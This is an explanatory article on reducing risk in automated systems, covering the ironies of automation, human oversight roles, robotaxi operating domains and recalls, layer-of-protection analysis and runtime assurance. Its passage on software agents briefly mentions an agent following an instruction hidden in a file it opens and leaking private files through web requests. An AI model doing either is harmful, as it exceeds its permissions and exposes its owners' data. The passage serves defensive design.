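# Reducing risk in highly automated systems, and the role of human oversight

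## What highly automated systems are and where people fit in

A highly automated system carries out most or all of a task, including its moment-to-moment decisions, without continuous human control. Examples include aircraft autopilots and many trading programs and factory control systems. Designers reduce the risk of accidents partly by limiting what the machine may do, adding safeguards that act automatically, and planning how it will stop when something breaks. They also give people a role. Engineers and psychologists have debated for more than forty years how much human involvement adds to safety, which seems to depend heavily on the role people are given.

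A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its sensors detect other road users, its software predicts where they will go and chooses a path, and its computer steers and brakes. It works only inside its operating domain, meaning the conditions (streets, speeds, weather) that its makers designed it for and that it has permission to run in.

In a chemical plant, a control system reads temperatures, pressures and flows and adjusts the valves in response, while a few operators sit in a control room. Often only some phases of operation are automated. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a plant may run and shut down automatically while people still handle start-up and abnormal conditions.

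A software agent is an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of steps. When asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, it reads the files, changes the code, runs it and decides from the result what to try next. A practitioner's blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, describes how agents usually do the job in office work while a human operator monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong.

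### Stages and levels of automation

The degree of automation varies in two ways. The first is how many stages of a task the machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over.

| Stage | Robotaxi | Chemical plant | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Cameras and radar scan the street | Sensors read temperature and pressure | The agent opens files and error logs |
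| Analysing it | Software predicts a cyclist's path | A computer infers that a cooling line is blocked | The agent infers which function causes the fault |
| Choosing an action | The planner opts to slow down | The controller opts to cut the feed | The agent picks a change to the code |
| Carrying it out | The computer brakes | A valve closes | The agent edits and runs the program |

Each stage can be automated largely independently of the others. In a hospital, software might make the whole diagnosis and a doctor choose the treatment, or the reverse.

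The second part is how much authority the machine has within a stage. The standard scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching their limits in deep water, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied work alone. As a compromise, a person supervised a computer and let it act by itself for short stretches. One experimental arm of the period could unscrew a nut when the operator pressed a button, then return control once the nut came free. The operator could interrupt it at any time by pulling on the control stick.

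Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. At the bottom, the person does everything. At successive levels above that, the machine offers a set of options, a shorter list, and then a single recommendation. In the middle, it acts only if the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it acts without asking or telling anyone.

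The degree of automation rises with both the stage of work a machine handles and its authority at that stage. Other things being equal, a machine that chooses actions is more automated than one that only analyses. The ranking is rough because nobody has a sound way to compare a system that fully controls analysis but chooses nothing with one that makes modest suggestions about what to do. Designers still need a scale like this because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, as Parasuraman and colleagues stressed. Experimenters have since measured those changes.

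For cars, the standards body SAE International uses a coarser ladder, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could). Three of its levels matter most for the human role:

- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road throughout and must be ready to correct it at any moment.
- **Level 3:** the car does all the driving within its operating domain, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it.
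- **Level 4:** the car does all the driving within its operating domain and, if it cannot continue, reaches a safe state without needing a person to take over.

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is a level 4 system. The levels describe how the work is divided between car and driver, not how well the car drives, so a level 4 shuttle limited to one campus road may drive worse than a good level 2 system on a motorway. Other industries have developed similar scales. A cross-industry review for the construction sector, in TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework V1.1a*, found that every scheme it covered ranged from levels that require human participation to a level that requires none.

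### Risk, and three points at which to reduce it

Risk means how often a harm occurs multiplied by how severe it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure in a reactor vessel climbs past its limit once every two years, that the plant's safeguards and operators fail to stop one such episode in a hundred, and that the release that follows injures four people on average. Then:

0.5 episodes a year × 0.01 not stopped × 4 injuries = 0.02 injuries a year

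That is an average of one injury every fifty years over a very long time. A plant where one worker suffers a burn every fifty years has the same average as this one, where four people are hurt together every two hundred years, but most people would not regard the two plants as alike. For a system with several kinds of harm, the total risk is the sum of such products, provided that there is a common scale for severity.

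Each of the three factors in the example corresponds to a point at which designers can reduce the risk:

- **Before a hazard arises.** The plant can store less of the dangerous chemical, the robotaxi company can keep its cars off icy roads, and the agent's owner can deny it permission to delete customer records. Hazards then arise less often.
- **While the hazard develops.** A relief valve opens, the car brakes for a pedestrian, or a person refuses a command that the agent proposes. Fewer hazards then turn into accidents.
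- **After control is lost.** A containment wall and an evacuation plan limit the injuries from a release, airbags protect the people in the car, and engineers restore the deleted records from a backup. The accident still happens but does less damage.

Human oversight happens mostly at the middle point, where a person can add risk as well as remove it. An operator makes a false intervention by shutting down a healthy process, as does a driver who grabs the wheel from a car that was steering correctly. An unnecessary emergency stop also has its own dangers. A fair assessment of any human role has to include the harms that the person causes.

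### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic reasons for doubting that a person can step in successfully when an automated system fails. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The irony in the title is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

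Bainbridge argued that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate them from the system. Designers make errors too, and she thought these were a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that the people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. More importantly, designers can automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate. Operators are left with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that may come with little support. Their two main tasks are to check that the automation is working and, when it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

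Taking over requires skills that automation gives people no chance to practise. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

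Automation can also leave operators without a current picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must step in suddenly has not had that time, so he acts on very little information. A process that needs a manual rescue is probably already misbehaving, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but he is likely to have neither.

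The remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plant managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write the readings in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

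Even a perfectly attentive monitor cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which is a weak check if the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

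The US National Research Council (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, also described a growing class of jobs in which operators have great responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge reasons from a fairly small number of studies, and her argument does not show that automation makes plants more dangerous overall. She cited an experiment in which manual control worked better for a single control loop, while an autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument also applies only where somebody has to rescue the system. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the system should do it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in a nuclear reactor, the plant needs a reliable automatic response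 whatever the cost, and if no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The ironies are most serious between these extremes, as with an aircraft in flight, which the crew must stabilise because they cannot switch it off.

Later authors have mostly found that the problem persists. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" for any solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. They also apply the term to two of the usual remedies, training and written procedures.

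### Human oversight and its four roles

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. The definition grew out of a research seminar in 2025. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. The work is often spread across several people or organisations. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition applies equally well to systems without AI, such as a plant's control system.

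The word "deliberate" excludes luck. A robotaxi passenger who happens to notice smoke is not an overseer, whereas an employee whose job is to watch the car's camera feeds is. The test of effectiveness excludes people who cannot change anything. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which a person has the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, draw a similar line between transparency, which lets a person understand the system, and oversight, which adds the authority and ability to step in. (European law now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.)

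Gaube and colleagues list three aims of human oversight, from least to most demanding. The first is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Even this requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The second is error detection, in which the person recognises inadequate behaviour in a system that is still running and decides whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the person corrects the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

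One of the paper's examples is software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. If the software crashes and a radiologist reads the scans unaided, that is handover. If she spots a bleed that the software missed, that is error detection. Synergy also requires that she not overrule the software when it correctly marks a bleed she would have missed. The paper tests its framework by documenting oversight in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. This exposed unclear responsibilities but did not measure whether oversight designed this way prevents harm.

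In practice people do this work in four main roles, which place quite different demands on them.

| Role | What the person does | What prompts an intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watches the system while it works | The person's own judgement, or an alarm | The driver of a level 2 car |
| Fallback | Stays available and takes over when needed | A request from the system, or its failure | The driver of a level 3 car |
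| Remote helper | Assists from a distance | Usually a request from the system | A worker who helps a robotaxi past roadworks |
| Reviewer | Judges a particular output, before or after it takes effect | The arrival of something to check | An engineer who approves an agent's change to a program |

The remote helper's job has two forms. In remote assistance, the helper answers a question or suggests a path, and the car still controls its own movement. In remote driving, the helper steers, brakes and accelerates the car directly.

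One person can hold several of these roles. A control-room operator monitors the system until something breaks, then becomes the fallback. Saghafian and colleagues describe "autonomy operators" on autonomous ships, who follow the vessel's condition and the surrounding traffic and also provide backup when the automation needs it. Their review covers only twelve articles, so it gives little support for general claims, but its findings are consistent with Bainbridge's account of the fallback role. The person in that role may have to drop another task, work out what is happening, assess the danger and choose the right action, and will probably be held responsible for the result, even though the job appears undemanding.

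## Limiting what the system may do, and widening the limits on evidence

An operating domain reduces risk before a hazard arises, by keeping the system out of conditions it cannot handle. Setting one up takes four steps. First, designers look for conditions in which the system could cause harm. Second, they write down the conditions in which it may run, precisely enough for a computer or an operator to check them. For example, "no heavy rain" needs to become a limit in millimetres per hour. Third, they add a way to detect when a condition no longer holds. Fourth, they specify whether the system then stops or hands over to a person or a backup.

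*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo and published by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a car that failed to respond properly to a hazard it had detected. In April 2026, the empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, but it slowed down and drove on. On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain of its whole fleet of 3,791 vehicles to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It enforced the new limit through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, which made safety depend much less on how a car reacted once it reached the water.

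Waymo called this an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent one, but it seems not to have been strict enough. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Blunt limits like this can be applied quickly, but this one left passengers in four cities without the service.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the boundary a company sets, and a Waymo map marks the extra territory that the DMV approved in November 2025. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces newer rules that also let officials declare emergency zones that the cars must leave or avoid.

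### Finding the hazards

Designers can only write limits for hazards they have thought of, so much depends on how they search for them. The traditional engineering method is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Analysts break the system into components and work out how each one could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. They then rank the failures by severity and likelihood. For a robotaxi, they might consider a camera lens fogging over and respond by adding a heater or forbidding the car to drive when the image blurs.

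FMECA suits equipment that breaks. It is weaker on accidents in which every component works as its designers intended and the combination is dangerous. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running one way and feedback the other. For each command, or control action, they ask when it would be unsafe:

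- if the controller does not give it when it is needed
- if the controller gives it when it is wrong
- if it comes too early or too late
- if it comes in the wrong order or lasts for the wrong length of time

Then they look for reasons why the controller might do any of these things, such as a mistaken picture of the situation.

A fault in Waymo's cars in autumn 2025 illustrates the difference. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but sometimes set off again too soon. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the sensors were fully functional. The software had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After a change in how it predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes computed that the waiting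 car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

An FMECA worksheet with rows for cameras, computers and brakes would have shown nothing wrong with any of them. An STPA worksheet would have a row for the command "proceed", so analysts would have to consider what happens if the car gets that command while the stop arm is out. Analysts can also extend FMECA to cover software functions. STPA doesn't guarantee that they will catch such a problem, because they have to repeat the analysis when an update changes how the software makes predictions.

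There is little evidence on which method works better in practice. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods at the University of Queensland. They ran three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry, on driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely controlled coal plant. Besides FMECA and STPA, the groups tried HAZID, a guided discussion of known hazards, and SAfER, which examines the strategies people use to decide what to do. Participants rated each method from 1 to 5.

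| Method | What analysts examine | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID | Known hazards and past events | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | Each component and how it can fail | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| STPA | Each control action and when it is unsafe | 3.25 | 3.83 |
| SAfER | How people choose what to do | 3.50 | 3.96 |

The effectiveness scores of the best and worst methods differ by about a quarter of a point, in a very small sample of volunteers. The follow-up surveys are missing for the haul truck workshop, the case closest to a self-driving car. The workshops also gave each method only 75 minutes and always ran the methods in the same order. Most importantly, the scores record what participants thought of the methods, not which method finds the hazards that later hurt people. The researchers noted that all four methods turned up similar information.

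The comments are more useful than the scores. Participants struggled to apply FMECA to interactions between people and machines. They found HAZID easy, but said it relies on people who know a system's history, and a new system has no history. They liked the STPA diagram because drawing it made the group agree on how the system worked. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough. For new systems, they suggested a hybrid in which analysts draw the STPA diagram, list the ways each control action can go wrong, and then rank those by likelihood and severity, as in FMECA.

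### Enforced limits and advisory ones

Designers can build a limit into the machine or state it in the manual. Tesla put the limit in the manual for Autopilot, a level 2 system that the driver must supervise. Tesla designed Autopilot for highways without crossing traffic and said roughly that in its instructions, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. A very similar crash killed another driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

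The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. After the Williston crash, it recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to restrict systems such as Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not do so. In its 2020 report on Delray Beach, the NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, and listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing factor. Tesla argued that an operating domain does not apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

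Tesla's argument would be stronger if drivers knew where the system was likely to fail. A driver who has crossed a hundred junctions on Autopilot without trouble will probably trust that experience more than the manual. The car can usually identify the type of road from satellite positioning and a map, so it can enforce limits on where Autopilot is used more reliably than a driver who has to remember them.

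Restricting a system to certain roads does not ensure that other conditions of safe operation, such as speed and driver attention, are met. Ford's BlueCruise permits hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has mapped, but it was in use during two fatal crashes on interstate highways in 2024. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, and asked Ford for changes to reduce excessive speeding and improve driver attention. Ford had enforced limits on speed and attention less strictly than limits on location.

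The same distinction applies to software agents. If an agent's owner instructs it not to touch the customer database, the limit is advisory, because the agent may misinterpret the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in a file it opens. If the owner never gives the agent the database password, the limit is enforced. Computer scientists call the general idea least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in a 1975 paper on computer security that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. An agent fixing a bug needs permission to read and change one project's code, and only until the bug is fixed.

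Owners can limit an agent in other ways. They can run it in an isolated test copy of the system, with no connection to the internet or to real customers, so that a mistake damages only the copy. They can set a spending cap with the bank or cloud provider, which refuses any charge above it. The cap limits the loss whatever the cause, so it helps with errors that nobody foresaw. Owners can also block irreversible actions, so that the agent drafts emails without sending them, or moves records to a bin that empties after thirty days.

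These limits work only if people configure them correctly. In 2026 several AI developers found that isolation they had relied on had been misconfigured. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that can read private files and send web requests can leak the files. An STPA diagram helps because it shows what the agent can reach through a chain of steps. Tight limits also make the agent get stuck more often, and busy people may then grant it broad access so that it stops asking for permission.

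### Widening the limits in stages

A domain that is too narrow makes the system useless, so operators usually start with a narrow one and expand it. California's rules require this kind of staged release. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) explains that a company must test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply for deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

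A company can use the number of miles driven without a harmful event to estimate an upper limit on the rate of such events. Suppose that these events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). If r were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n miles without an event, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

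Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car does better than that:

3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles rather than 1.09, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. The estimated rate fell to 1.06 in the first half of 2025, which raises the requirement to about 283 million. These figures assume no deaths during the test. A single death would raise the original 275 million to about 435 million, even if the robotaxi was not at fault. To measure a rate like 1.09 to within 20%, rather than only show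 that it is below a limit, a company would need about 8.8 billion miles.

Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock gave the human rate of reported crashes as 190 per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that a car does no worse. If a car completes California's 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 6,000 per 100 million miles, more than thirty times the human rate. The requirement can reveal that a car drives very badly, but meeting it doesn't show that the car drives as well as a person.

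Large fleets can now reach the bigger numbers. When NHTSA opened its investigation of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in October 2025, it noted that they had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. But the formula assumes a constant rate, and every software update may change it. The release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use from mid-September until Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. At two million miles a week, that is about 14 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles alone would show only that the death rate was below about 21 per 100 million miles, nearly twenty times the human rate.

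In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman objects to safety claims based on accumulated mileage, arguing that if the fault was new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict it. Those miles are still some evidence of the fleet's general safety, since successive releases presumably share much of their code, so the objection goes a little too far if it means they should be ignored. But it is a good reason not to treat a long record as proof that the latest version is safe in a particular situation.

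A small trial can also miss a fault that occurs every week in a large fleet. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the school-bus behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one per million miles. If a fault occurs at random once per million miles, a 50,000-mile trial has about a 5% chance of encountering it, while the whole fleet would encounter it about twice a week. Longer trials help, but choosing routes and times likely to expose the fault requires much less driving. A car that follows school routes at half past seven in the morning will encounter more stopped buses in a week than a car driving at random will in months.

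### Correcting the limits after incidents

Trials miss things, so operators depend on reports from the road to learn when a limit is wrong. These reports also have gaps. US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but that requirement doesn't cover a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Many of the known cases come from Austin, Texas, and Koopman pointed out that this is mainly because Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, the reports depended on somebody seeing the car.

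Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October, a company committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. A few days later the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were going to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email of 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply and noted that the district had documented 19 violations.

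Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when the company announced a recall in December, it said it believed the software fixes were sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to be brought in or changed because every car already had the new software. In such a case a recall is largely a formal record. The company has to tell the regulator what the defect was and how it fixed it, and the regulator can later check whether the fix worked.

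The violations continued. The district had already reported five in November after an earlier update, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, though some of those may have happened before every car had the final version. That does not explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, or the one on 25 March that Audacy reported. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. It said most of the incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

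A fix can fall short when the same dangerous action has several causes. The November update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way. On 12 January the car stopped, but it drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A ban on driving near schools at certain hours would have prevented many of the violations, even if nobody understood the cause. Waymo had imposed that kind of limit for floods within a day.

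There is a case for Waymo's refusal. If its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, as its safety chief maintained in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), then taking them off the road puts children at more risk from the drivers who replace them. None of the incidents behind the recall involved a collision. Koopman disputed that the cars are safer, and his rough calculation suggested that their record of school-bus violations might be ten times worse than that of human drivers. He did not set out the calculation in his post, so his figure is weak evidence, but Waymo was judging its own record when it decided to keep driving. Koopman proposed that regulators give robotaxis something like the penalty points on a human licence. Enough points would force the company to stop or to exclude the situation from its domain.

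A regulator in California eventually imposed a limit of this kind, over a different problem. Waymo began carrying passengers on the state's freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it restricted freeway driving the next day, changed the software and began to reopen freeways on 25 June. In the autumn, three more cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

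On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California until the company shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reported that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The company said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which is the first step in California's staged release.

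## Protection that acts without waiting for a person

Limiting a system to an operating domain avoids many hazards, but some arise inside that domain. For example, a cooling pump can fail while a chemical plant is within every limit its designers set. Engineers therefore add protection that detects the danger and acts by itself, often before a person could work out what is wrong.

The classic protective system has its own sensor, its own logic and one simple action. In a chemical plant, the sensor measures the pressure in the reactor, the logic compares it with a fixed limit, and a valve cuts off the feed if the pressure exceeds that limit. None of these parts belongs to the control system that runs the plant. If the two systems shared a pressure gauge and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would let the pressure climb and the protection would never trip. Keeping the action simple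 also matters, because engineers can test a shutoff valve far more thoroughly than software that has to run a whole process.

Plants usually have several safeguards that act in turn, as a diagram in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC/ISA 61511* (2017) shows. The control system normally holds the pressure steady. If the pressure rises to a first threshold, an alarm sounds and an operator tries to correct it. At a higher threshold, the protective system shuts the process down. Above that, a mechanical device such as a relief valve opens. A safeguard is a protection layer if it can prevent the accident by itself when the earlier ones have failed.

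### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers estimate the combined effect with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, specialists at a 1997 conference agreed that the method needed a book, which appeared in 2001. The calculation starts with the initiating event, meaning whatever sets off the dangerous sequence, and multiplies its frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand:

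accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

Suppose that the cooling pump fails once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, and so does the relief valve. Then:

0.1 events a year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year

That is one accident in a million years, or one in a thousand years for a company with a thousand such reactors. The operator makes the accident ten times rarer, and the two automatic layers together make it ten thousand times rarer.

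Analysts may not count everything that seems helpful. Teaching slides from Purdue University require a layer to target the specific hazard, to be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, to cut the risk at least tenfold, and to leave records that somebody can audit. Training and preventive maintenance don't count as layers, and the operator counts only once, however many alarms there are. Even that single credit has conditions. The alarm must sound where somebody is always present, and the operator needs a procedure and training for it. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* adds the time available and the effect of nuisance alarms to the factors that analysts should consider. (How reliably people respond in time is a large subject of its own.)

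The independence rule changes the result more often than expected. If a stuck gauge starts the episode and also drives the alarm, the alarm doesn't sound. The analyst then can't count the operator's response as protection, and the calculated likelihood of an accident rises tenfold.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts automatic protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6 (2024)* gives the ranges for functions that act only on demand:

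| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 times |

The automatic shutdown in the example, with a failure probability of exactly 0.01, is at the top of SIL 1, the lowest level. The standard's levels don't apply to people or to purely mechanical devices such as relief valves. If they did apply to people, an operator who misses one alarm in ten would fall just short of SIL 1.

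These probabilities depend heavily on testing. A shutdown valve may sit idle for years, and if it seizes, nobody knows until there is a test or an emergency. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ a year and technicians test the valve every T years. A failure then stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. With a rate of 0.02 a year and annual tests, that probability is 0.01. If the company tests the same valve only every five years, it rises to 0.05, and the accident becomes five times more likely.

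### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a plant has two identical shutdown channels, either of which can stop the process, and each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But the same technician may have miscalibrated both, or a cold night may freeze both sensor lines. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

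The beta-factor model, which *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology (2024)* describes as the best known and most widely used, splits each channel's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that disables both channels, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 5% and p at 0.01:

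0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006

So both channels fail about 6 times in 10,000 demands, six times the rate given by simple multiplication. The shared causes make up only a twentieth of each channel's failures but account for most of the joint failures. A third identical channel would hardly help, because it would nearly eliminate joint failures from independent causes but leave those from shared causes at 5 in 10,000.

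The same correction applies across layers. If the reactor's shutdown system and relief valve had 5% of their failures in common, perhaps because the same deposit can block both, the accident would happen about once in 170,000 years rather than once in a million. Engineers reduce β by making the safeguards different. They measure pressure in one channel and temperature in the other, buy the equipment from different manufacturers, and have different people test each safeguard. Software is the hardest case because two copies of a program given the same input will make the same mistake.

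The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel at once, whether there are two or five. Alternatives such as the alpha-factor model estimate separately how often a shared cause disables two channels, three channels and so on, but they need more data. Choosing β is also partly guesswork without failure records. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), from a project for the Norwegian petroleum industry, uses operating experience to derive values for particular kinds of equipment.

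A figure such as one in a million years is therefore best read as a consequence of the assumptions behind it, since no plant will run long enough to check it. It is more useful for comparing designs and finding the weakest layer than as a prediction.

### A simple controller that can take over from a clever one

A shutdown valve suits a process that can stop. A drone in the air has to keep flying, so its protection needs to fly it. Runtime assurance deals with this problem by checking a system's behaviour while it runs and intervening if it is about to break a safety rule. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts:

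- **An advanced controller** performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. It might be a neural network.
- **A baseline controller** performs modestly, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- **A decision module** watches the state of the system and gives control to the baseline controller when necessary.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The decision module must switch while the baseline controller can still prevent an accident, which may be well before anything looks wrong. For example, if a warehouse vehicle has a top speed of 5 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second each second, it needs up to 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres to stop. If the module checks five times a second, the vehicle can travel another metre between checks. The module therefore has to switch as soon as it detects an obstacle within 6 metres, plus a margin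 for sensor error.

Simplex is attractive because engineers only have to verify its two simple parts. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA, describe it as an emerging way to bring machine learning and other unverified software into safety-critical applications. Phan's Neural Simplex Architecture adds a module that retrains a neural controller after it outputs an unsafe action, so that it needs overriding less often.

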